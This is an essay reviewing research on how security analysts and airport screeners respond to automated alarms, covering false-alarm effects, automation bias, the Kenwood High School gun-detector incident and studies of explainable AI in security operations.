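The cry-wolf effect means that people respond more slowly, or less often, to alarms after many false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms are so common in safety work because designers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

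Alert fatigue means that the number of alerts exhausts analysts' time and attention. Ndichu and colleagues define it as a measurable quantity, such as the share of alerts left without a decision, exceeding what a SOC can tolerate. Such a quantity is easy to monitor, but it doesn't identify the cause. A SOC with too few staff would meet the definition even if every analyst were rested and trusted the tools.

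Algorithm aversion, a term from forecasting research, means that people use a tool less after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperforms them.

Each of these can occur alone:

- An analyst gets five alerts a shift from a tool that is no better than the analyst at spotting attacks. Nine in ten are false, and the analyst starts leaving them for hours. This is the cry-wolf effect.
- During an outbreak, a tool raises 900 correct alerts in one shift, and an exhausted analyst never opens the last 300. This is alert fatigue.
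- A malware detector is right on 95% of files and the analyst on 85%. The detector has never raised a false alarm, but it passes one obviously malicious file, and the analyst stops acting on its alarms. This is algorithm aversion.

The facts of the Target case don't show which of these, if any, was the cause. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

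### Screeners who dismissed true alarms

The best evidence of a cry-wolf effect in threat detection comes from *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020). At a simulated checkpoint, 122 working airport screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives while a simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. Trained screeners can recognise a complete bomb by its wires, detonator and power source, but a bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

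*Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, describes the three detectors. One resembled the equipment then in use. Another had a higher alarm threshold, so it had fewer hits and fewer false alarms. The "risk-based" detector simulated an airport that switches on the standard equipment for only a quarter of bags. The d' and accuracy figures in the table follow from the hit and false-alarm rates if about 9% of images contained explosives, as the reported PPVs imply.

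| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Accuracy | PPV | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 81% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 50% | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 88% | 30% | 32% |

With the standard detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. If the detector flagged 86 of every 100 bare explosives, screeners would have dismissed about 43 of those 86.

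PPV predicted how often screeners followed alarms, while accuracy did not. The risk-based detector was more accurate than the standard one, but screeners followed its alarms about equally often. Accuracy also counts the harmless bags on which the detector correctly gave no alarm, and these don't help a screener judge whether a red frame is correct. d' was no better a predictor, because it was the same for the first two detectors. It did affect how many explosives screeners found, since both detectors with the higher d' helped considerably with bare explosives.

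The close match between PPV and compliance does not by itself show distrust, because a perfect screener would produce the same match. If a detector's PPV is 30%, that screener would follow exactly the 30% of alarms that are true. Dismissed true alarms are better evidence of distrust, although a screener might also dismiss one because the explosive looks harmless. CASRA reports that screeners ignored true alarms especially with the standard detector, which is consistent with a cry-wolf effect.

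The screeners were selective about which alarms they dismissed. Even on the hardest targets, they followed about half of the standard detector's true alarms, compared with the roughly 28% they would have followed if they had dismissed alarms at random. They also cleared most of its false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags for searching as screeners with the other detectors. They were confident about complete bombs and found 79% to 88% of them, even when the detector found only 21%.

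False alarms are a bigger problem at real checkpoints. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of images there contain explosives, nearly all of them tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the standard detector's alarms would be correct. CASRA expected newer CT-based detectors to bring the false alarm rate below 5%. But if 1.5% of bags contained explosives, a detector that caught 86% of them and flagged 5% of harmless bags would still be wrong in about four out of five alarms.

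### Novices and experts

Whether ignoring an aid does harm depends partly on how well the person performs without it. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Half of each group had an aid and half worked alone. All participants judged 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or knife.

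The aid gave the right output on 75% of images. It always raised an alarm when there was a weapon, but it sometimes marked the wrong object or raised a false alarm. Participants could choose a frame around the suspected object, a general warning or no help. The table's middle two rows are approximate because they are derived from each group's average d' and response threshold.

| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
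|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Bags with a weapon rejected | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Harmless bags rejected | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Weapon marked correctly | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The aid improved the students' d' but not the screeners'. The difference between these effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and each group had only 15 people. Even with the aid, the students were far worse than screeners working without it.

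The aid may still have helped the screeners. It made both groups readier to reject a bag. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe this change as fewer "threat" responses, but their figures imply more. Screeners rejected more of the bags that contained weapons but also more harmless ones, which would be a worthwhile trade-off if missing a weapon is much worse than searching a bag needlessly. However, their increase in correctly marked weapons was not significant, so they probably rejected some of the extra bags because of the wrong object.

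Screeners followed 76% of the aid's alarms and students 58%, although their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The difference in alarms followed is unsurprising because most alarms were on bags with a weapon, which screeners were better at seeing. Students therefore followed the aid less, even though they had more to gain from it. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid turned it off for the whole experiment, but the results for screeners suggest that this did little harm to their performance.

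Trained screeners can need an aid too. They find guns and knives easily, but working screeners in the other experiment gained a lot from a good detector when they searched for bare explosives. An aid helps most when it can find things that its user can't, which is also when the user is least able to confirm that its alarms are right.

### What SOC analysts say about false alarms

SOC researchers have mostly asked people about alarms and rarely tested how they respond to them. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 55 papers with user studies, of which 34 used interviews and seven used field exercises. Only 14 papers stated that all their participants were SOC professionals.

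The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate of the share of the SOC's alarms that were false. The analyst said the team still had to look at them. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

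One interviewee described a customer that sold a product called something like a "drop table", probably a folding side table. DROP TABLE is also a database command, which attackers can insert into a web form to destroy data. Every sale of the table set off an alarm for this attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack, but each sale gave them another reason to dismiss its alarms.

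A 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues seems to contradict this, because the SOC staff interviewed did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to benign triggers, which are alarms set off by harmless activity. Analysts still have to investigate these alarms but may not blame the tool for them, because the rule worked as intended.

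Newer evidence doesn't settle how often analysts dismiss correct alarms. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks, so better responses to those alerts could not have caught every attack. In Crowley's 2026 survey, practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, at 14%. Having too many alerts that they couldn't look into was also an option, so at most 14% chose it.

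*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools to SOCs. On average, their organisations left about 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Forty percent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Sixty percent said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. These answers fit alert fatigue better than the cry-wolf effect, but the survey did not separate alerts that people distrusted from those they had no time for.

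### Where the alert counts come from

Articles about alert fatigue often repeat the same few figures for the number of alerts a SOC receives. Most of these figures come from surveys that security vendors commissioned.

The figure of 11,000 a day comes from Forrester's *The 2020 State Of Security Operations* (2020), a study for the vendor Palo Alto Networks (2020). The figure of 4,484 comes from *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023) by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software and has repeated the survey since. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* covered the next survey, and Techzine and Vectra AI (2026) both describe the latest.

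| Vendor and year | People surveyed | Alerts a day | Share not dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 2020 | 315 | over 11,000 | – |
| Vectra AI, 2023 | 2,000 | 4,484 | 67% |
| Vectra AI, 2024 | hundreds | 3,832 | 62% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | about 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 28% |

The gap between the median and the mean in the last row shows how a few very large organisations can raise an average. The surveys may also count different things. Practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished the alerts that individual tools produce from the alarms that a SIEM generates by combining them, so one alarm can represent many alerts.

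Some figures also changed meaning as people repeated them. The 2023 report says analysts are "unable to deal with" 67% of alerts, which is different from choosing to ignore them. For the following year, Vectra AI's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools as SOC Teams Struggle* says practitioners can realistically deal with 38% of alerts. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* describes the remaining 62% as ignored.

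The 2023 report gives 83% both as the share of analysts who say that the alerts they can't deal with are false positives and as the share of those alerts that are false positives. Its estimate that manual triage costs US organisations $3.3 billion a year assumes that analysts spend 83% of their triage time on false alerts, so the estimate has little basis if 83% is a share of analysts.

The exact number of alerts is uncertain, but Fuchs shows that giving ten minutes to each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. A SOC with that many alerts and fewer analysts has to leave some unexamined, however much its analysts trust the tools.

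### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Dismissing an alarm without a full investigation can be the right decision. The argument has four premises:

1. The PPV is low, so any one alarm is probably false.
2. A proper check costs time that the analyst could spend on something more useful.
3. A miss is not costly enough to justify checking at such a low probability.
4. The analyst's own evidence is good enough to tell which alarms are safe to dismiss.

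The detector with a PPV of 8% raised 90 true and 999 false alerts. If a quick look makes 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones seem harmless, the analyst will dismiss about 899 false alerts and 9 true ones, so each dismissed alert has a 1% chance of being real. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as investigating a false alert, an alert is worth escalating only when its chance of being real is above about 2%. Dismissing these alerts is then the right policy, even though it lets nine attacks through.

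The same reasoning does not hold for the screeners. Of 100 alarms from the standard detector, 30 were true. Suppose all 30 were for bare explosives and screeners dismissed half of them, along with 90% of the 70 false alarms. They would have dismissed 15 true alarms and 63 false ones, so a dismissed bag would have had a 19% chance of containing an explosive. That is nearly ten times the threshold, and checking a bag again is quick. The screeners' own evidence was too weak to justify the dismissals, because the explosives the detector found were the ones that looked harmless to people.

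A low average PPV can also mislead analysts about a particular alarm. An analyst who has seen fifty table sales set off the database alarm has good reason to dismiss the next alarm if it matches an order. If it doesn't match one, the earlier false alarms are little evidence that this one is false. Analysts who stop opening a type of alert may also not notice if an update makes it much more reliable.

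The time investigations take is a stronger point in the argument's favour. In Kohgadai's survey, the median investigation took about 45 minutes. Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day, leaves 28 uninvestigated and later finds that three of those skipped in a year mattered. Investigating the roughly 10,000 skipped alerts would have taken about 7,700 hours, or 2,600 hours for each one that mattered. At the $48 an hour that the 2023 Vectra AI report uses for analysts' pay, that is about $120,000 each. Skipping them was reasonable if such an incident costs less than this. The calculation counts only the misses that were discovered, so it understates the risk of skipping alerts.

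Finally, the analyst may not suffer the consequences of a miss. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks described the opposite pressure. They tended to forward anything suspicious because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Either response can be rational for the analyst but bad for the organisation.

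### Whether explanations can restore the response

An explanation could help analysts respond to more true alarms by letting them recognise false ones faster. Suppose a full check takes 45 minutes, but a display with the right evidence lets the analyst rule out a false alarm in two minutes. Checking alarms that are much less likely to be real would then be worthwhile, and an analyst who had stopped opening them might start again.

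Interviews give this idea some support. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that they couldn't have much respect for an alarm if the tool didn't give a reason for it. Analysts thought more highly of alarms from rules they had written themselves, but this may not be because they knew the reasons for those alarms, since the rules also fitted their organisation better.

In Müller and colleagues' chocolate-mould study, boxes marking suspected faults helped participants reject false alarms faster, but misplaced boxes also led them to reject correct alarms. Faults were common, so participants had little reason to start ignoring alarms (the cry-wolf effect).

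The red frames in the 122-screener experiment showed exactly where to look, and screeners still dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Showing the location lets a person reject false alarms quickly only if true and false alarms look different there. In a SOC, the equivalent would be an explanation that includes the deciding fact, such as the matching furniture order, which a list of the features that raised the model's score would often leave out.

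None of these studies tested whether people who can quickly dismiss false alarms become more willing to respond to later true ones. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of analysts the same alerts over several weeks, show only one group the deciding evidence, and compare how many true alerts each group investigated. Response times alone would not be enough, because analysts who had learned to dismiss every alert would also be fast.

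## Why analysts accept wrong outputs

Analysts also make the opposite mistake of trusting a tool when it is wrong. They investigate its false alarms, or they close a real attack because the tool labeled it harmless. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias or complacency, and designers often propose explanations as the remedy.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Complacency means checking the system too little, given how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do.

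If an attacker logs in with jsmith's stolen password and the tool labels the login harmless, a complacent analyst closes the ticket without opening the logs. An analyst with automation bias opens them, sees the 50 MB transfer, and assumes it was a backup because the tool found nothing wrong. A reminder to look at the logs could help the complacent analyst, but it would not help the analyst who looked and gave the transfer too little weight.

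An analyst who accepts a wrong output may have examined the evidence carefully and made the same error as the model, so a single mistake can't establish automation bias or complacency. To detect automation bias, researchers have to compare people who saw the wrong advice with people who judged the same case without it. Detecting complacency requires a record of what people checked and a standard for how much they should have checked. That standard can be low when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong on one alert in 1,000 and a full check takes 20 minutes, analysts would need about 330 hours to catch one error, so it may be right to leave most alerts unchecked.

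### The gun detector at Kenwood High School

In October 2025, an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn and, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, handcuffed and searched him and three friends. Most of the people involved either rejected the alert or never dealt with the detector, so this was not simply a case of people trusting a machine.

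The detector, made by Omnilert, looks for firearms in school camera footage. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school district. Trained safety officials in the district then validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

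The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

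Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

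| Who | What they did | Whether they over-relied on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's staff | Reviewed the alert and forwarded it | Perhaps, but others still had to check it |
| Two safety officials and a police representative | Cancelled the alert within two minutes | No |
| Principal | Watched the video and reported the alert | Unclear |
| School resource officer | Called the precinct | Relied on the principal's report |
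| Responding officers | Detained and searched the students | Responded to a report of an armed person |

The principal acted on a wrong output, which counts as over-reliance under the usual case-by-case definition. Complacency about the detector's verdict is not an obvious explanation, because the principal did examine the image. The principal showed automation bias only if they would have judged the same image differently without an alert, which nobody can know. The inspector general described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the student's fingers, near the hip or pocket. The student told The Banner that the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

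The missed cancellation is a better explanation than excessive trust. A principal with a perfectly accurate view of the detector could still have called for help after seeing an ambiguous image and no sign that anyone had checked it. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law summarises its student clients' complaint, which similarly alleges that gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation allowed the armed response to go ahead. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would have shown the suspicious image but not any later cancellation.

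Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, citing the complaint, that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation either. They received the alert as a person's report of someone with a weapon, though it had begun as a computer's guess about an object. The complaint quotes one officer as saying "It's the Omnilert" after the searches, so at least that officer apparently connected the call with the detector.

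The inspector general's figures also show why the cancellation mattered so much. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required police notification. Even at 1%, sending armed officers to every forwarded alert would make sense only if failing to respond to a real threat were more than 99 times as harmful as a needless armed response. Some people would accept that ratio for a school shooting, but in this case a two-minute review had already found no threat.

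According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. If so, the score was probably far too high for conditions in these schools, unless very few of the forwarded alerts had similar scores.

A Nashville lawsuit concerns the opposite error. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's detector was running but did not identify the gun before the first shots. No court has established this. Complacency would be relevant if staff had watched less closely because the detector was on, but the allegations Matthews reports are about the detector's limitations, not how closely staff were watching.

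### Automation bias in security tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security task. In it, 9,000 members of the public in nine countries identified aircraft with suggestions from a human or an AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. The study measured participants' knowledge of AI but not their skill at recognising threats, so it can't show how a trained analyst would behave. It does give a SOC some reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will make its staff more careful.

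Wrong advice can lead working screeners to miss threats even when they reject the advice. In the airport experiment with misplaced red frames, certified screeners rejected most of the wrong frames but missed more of the knives elsewhere in the bag. These misses look more like a failure to check enough of the image than like automation bias.

Surveys that ask analysts whether they trust AI too much are better evidence of how much analysts worry about automation bias than of how often it happens. People who have accepted a wrong output often don't know that it was wrong. In the city-photo experiment, for example, most people shown inflated confidence scores did not notice a problem. Those who admit to over-trusting AI may be describing a general worry or their colleagues.

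### The argument for explanations

Many designers hope that analysts who can see why a model reached its verdict will notice when the reasons are bad. For this to prevent over-reliance, five things have to be true:

1. Analysts consult the explanations.
2. The explanations are faithful to what the model computed.
3. Explanations of wrong verdicts look different from explanations of right ones.
4. Analysts can see the difference.
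5. Checking an explanation costs less than investigating the alert directly.

Tests have already cast doubt on whether saliency maps and feature attributions faithfully reflect the model, since these explanations vary with the method and sometimes from one run to the next. The other conditions depend on people as well as software, and a working SOC is the best place to test whether analysts consult explanations.

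### Sandia's live deployment

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes such a test by Sandia National Laboratories, which also ran the spam experiment. Eleven analysts at a large company took weekly turns as the main incident handler. A classifier labelled suspicious files, including PDFs, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used a version of SHAP to rank the ten features that most influenced each verdict, with red bars for features that suggested malware and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file.

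Software recorded the analysts' clicks and other activity without interrupting their work, for 36 days before the new explanation tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. In that time the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation tool for 2 of the 9 events in the earlier period and the new one for 2 of the 8 in the later period.

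Analysts saw the classifier's verdict on their main dashboard, but to see the explanation they had to open a separate file-scanning program and expand a menu. The researchers held one day of training, and some analysts later said they didn't use the explanation tool because they had missed it. Low use under these conditions doesn't show that analysts would ignore an explanation placed beside the verdict.

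Nyre-Yu and colleagues nevertheless came to think they had been wrong in their basic assumption that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage. Checking detectors' reasoning was not part of the job, and the analysts had quicker sources of evidence, including the suspicious file itself. Other tools had already blocked the obvious malware automatically, so the remaining cases were hard ones on which several good detectors often disagreed. Knowing why one detector had classified a file as malicious would not resolve that disagreement.

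There are too few events to tell how often analysts open explanations. Even if the eight later events were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The published counts also cover only the 17 promoted events, not the other 2,817 alerts, which would include any real threat an analyst dismissed because the classifier called it benign.

The deployment also doesn't establish whether the analysts over-relied on the classifier. They agreed with it on 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite verdict. Nyre-Yu and colleagues suggest that analysts trusted the classifier enough not to explore its explanations, but they also say that analysts used other tools to validate its output. If so, the analysts were checking the verdicts and didn't need the explanations to do it. The published event data show whether analysts agreed with the classifier but not which verdicts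 were correct, so they can't support a firm conclusion about accuracy. Among events where analysts viewed an explanation, the average time open rose from 85 minutes to 724, but each average covers only two events, and one of the two behind the higher figure stayed open for 23 hours.

The trust questionnaire was even less informative because only one of the 11 analysts completed it. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier paper on the same deployment, states that the tools increased trust, but the later paper states only that they were intended to.

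### The people who maintain the model

The specialists who trained the classifier and monitored its performance were more interested in the explanations. Their job includes finding wrong predictions, working out their causes and deciding which files to add to the training data. An explanation can help with this even if it takes too long to read during triage.

The evidence comes from three interviews of about an hour each, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues warn against generalising from them. All three interviewees said the classifier's output was hard to judge because the display lacked a confidence score. The maintainers knew what the feature names meant, but analysts might not. For example, "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things to someone unfamiliar with how the model worked. The display also did not link a feature to the part of the file that had produced it, so an analyst who wanted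 to see the evidence had to look for it in another program.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts defer to a wrong verdict and maintainers then treat the analysts' decision as correct, the model could learn to repeat its mistake. Maintainers sometimes repeat an investigation before adding a file to the training data, which reduces this risk.

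### Contradictory explanations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Analysts who do open an explanation may not be able to use it. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes adding explanations to a tool for cyber analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The tool's model predicted whether Python source files contained machine-learning code, to help analysts decide which parts of a software system needed more testing. The explanations, generated with SHAP and LIME, highlighted the words that counted for or against each prediction.

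The researchers used both SHAP and LIME, partly to check each method's results against the other's. Sometimes SHAP marked a word as strong support for the verdict while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. This confused users, and Suh and colleagues suspect that such conflicts also make people distrust the model. The two methods define a word's influence differently, so they can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, but an analyst who sees both results can't tell which to believe.

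Some users thought the explanations would retrain the model and correct its mistakes. Users also found it tedious to inspect individual highlighted words and wanted a summary that would interrupt their work less.

Users also gave some positive feedback, saying that having any explanation at all made them more confident in using AI. This is encouraging only if the AI is reliable. One user asked whether the model should be using words like "def" and "print", which appear in many Python programs. That question is useful to a developer, but the answer would not tell an analyst whether a particular file contains machine-learning code.

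One file in the tool's example display shows how a wrong verdict could come with a sensible explanation. Its name, "uses_np_no_ml.py", suggests that it uses NumPy, a popular mathematics library, but contains no machine learning. The model still gave it an 87.4% chance of containing machine learning. Suh and colleagues mention "numpy" as a word the model relied on, and highlighting it would look as reasonable in this file as in one the model classified correctly.

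These are early impressions from demonstrations to stakeholders and people similar to the intended users. The researchers had not yet done a formal evaluation, and the task was classifying code, not detecting attacks.

### Explanations of right and wrong verdicts

A controlled experiment makes it easier to test whether people accept fewer wrong verdicts when they see an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions.

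Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow it more would raise their accuracy. In one of those studies, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

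When the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, the two together did better than either alone on every task. Adding explanations to the AI's verdict and confidence did not significantly improve performance further. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants accepted more wrong verdicts when they saw explanations, which suggests that explanations of wrong verdicts didn't look different from explanations of right ones, or that participants didn't notice the difference.

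A pilot study suggests that people can accept a wrong verdict because the explanation shows only the evidence for it. Three groups of 50 people judged beer reviews, and two of the groups saw reviews with highlighted words. For one of those two, the highlights marked only words that supported the AI's verdict. If a review opened with praise and ended with criticism, a reader could see the highlighted praise, agree that the review was positive and stop before the criticism. A classifier can highlight some supporting words in almost any review, so this kind of explanation looks much the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. A list of the features that most raised an alert's score has the same weakness.

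Another group also saw the words that supported the opposite verdict, in a different colour. This group over-relied on the AI less, but performed worse overall than the group with one-sided highlights. Bansal and colleagues then tried a compromise that explained both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. It did not significantly improve accuracy either, and it could not help when the AI was wrong but its confidence was high, because the explanation was still one-sided.

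Experiments from 2026 have not overturned the beer-review result. In both the drone study and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. However, beer reviews are very different from intrusion alerts, and a trained analyst may notice things that an online worker doesn't.

### What a person can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the model's verdict. Fok and Weld note that explanations usually describe how the model reached its verdict, but a person making a decision needs to know whether the verdict is correct.

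Their main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a way through, and the person must decide whether to accept the prediction. With only a yes or no, the person can trust the AI, ignore it or solve the whole maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was slow to find.

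Feature attributions rarely help analysts catch a wrong output. If the highlighted features match what an analyst already believes, they may confirm a mistake. Fok and Weld suggest that when the features don't match, people often find it easier to explain the difference away than to reconsider. An explanation shown before people have formed their own view can also anchor them to the AI's answer. At best, an attribution exposes an obvious flaw, such as a PDF detector that relies on the paper size.

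Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. They asked whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Type of explanation | Results | Better together than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Did not allow verification | 24 | 3, but the AI's verdict and confidence achieved this without explanations |

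The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. All five successes came from mazes or question-answering tasks, and one is disputed. Fok and Weld count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, while Bansal and colleagues list it among the studies in which people and the AI together did not outperform the AI alone. Fok and Weld were also co-authors of the Bansal paper, so even overlapping groups of researchers can classify the same study differently. Such counts depend heavily on judgement, especially when a study doesn't report the AI's exact accuracy.

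If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation doesn't always have to be faithful to how the model reached its output. A route through a maze is valid even if the AI found it another way, and an analyst can confirm that an address belongs to a known attacker without knowing whether the detector used that fact. A perfectly faithful SHAP list might not help the analyst verify the output at all. Fok and Weld also cite studies in which models simple enough to explain exactly did not lead to significantly better decisions than complex models with approximate explanations.

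Explanations are least able to help when the tool has missed a threat, because it is harder to prove that a threat is absent than that one is present. A highlighted route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an assistant can support the verdict "malicious" with a log entry that shows an attacker's program encrypting files. It can sometimes show that a particular alert has an innocent cause, as with the furniture order that set off the database alarm. But no single log entry can prove that a computer is free of intruders, and no highlighted region can prove that a bag contains no weapon.

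### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation can let analysts check an output and still take too long to read. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake. The paper concludes that explanations may have failed to reduce over-reliance in some earlier studies because they did not make checking much easier than doing the task.

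On this account, accepting a wrong output isn't always a bias. It can be a reasonable decision not to spend effort on a check. A simple version of the calculation is

net benefit of a check = chance the verdict is wrong × share of errors the check catches × harm of an error − cost of the check

Suppose a verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. Reading the explanation takes 2 minutes, while investigating the alert directly takes 20 minutes and catches 90% of errors. The table shows when an analyst would do best to read the explanation, with the harm of an uncaught error expressed in minutes of work.

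| Errors the explanation exposes | Reading it beats accepting the verdict when an error costs more than | Direct investigation beats reading it when an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 10% | 200 minutes | 225 minutes |

Using an explanation is the best choice in a wide range of cases if it exposes most errors. If it exposes few, the analyst should almost always accept the verdict or go straight to the evidence instead. When missed malware leads to days of work, direct investigation is the best choice in both rows. That would make the Sandia analysts' behaviour sensible, although the researchers did not measure the time involved. The calculation leaves out the important possibility that an explanation could shorten the direct investigation by pointing to the right log entry or part of a file.

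The account also depends on people knowing which checks are available. At Kenwood, the easiest check was to look for a cancellation message, which would have taken seconds, but the principal was looking at an enlarged image on a phone and did not notice that there was a message.

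## Ways to make reliance more appropriate

Showing an explanation beside the AI's verdict seldom helps people catch wrong verdicts. Designers can instead change when the analyst sees the verdict, what the tool shows in its place, how the analyst trains, or who makes the decision. Each change has a drawback, usually added time or extra investigations of harmless cases. Most tests of these changes on working staff come from airports.

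### Judging before seeing the verdict

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The tool might delay its verdict, show it only on request, or hide it until the analyst has entered their own. An analyst who has already formed a view of the jsmith login can compare it with the tool's verdict, and has a reason to look again if the two differ.

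*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these three versions with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some went through a forcing step, and some had no AI.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
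|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its advice. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, because people seem to have rejected more good advice too. The averages imply that, on meals where the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

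Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance when they looked for shortest paths through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. However, *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions work less well than complete ones, which fits the idea that people catch errors when they can check an answer easily.

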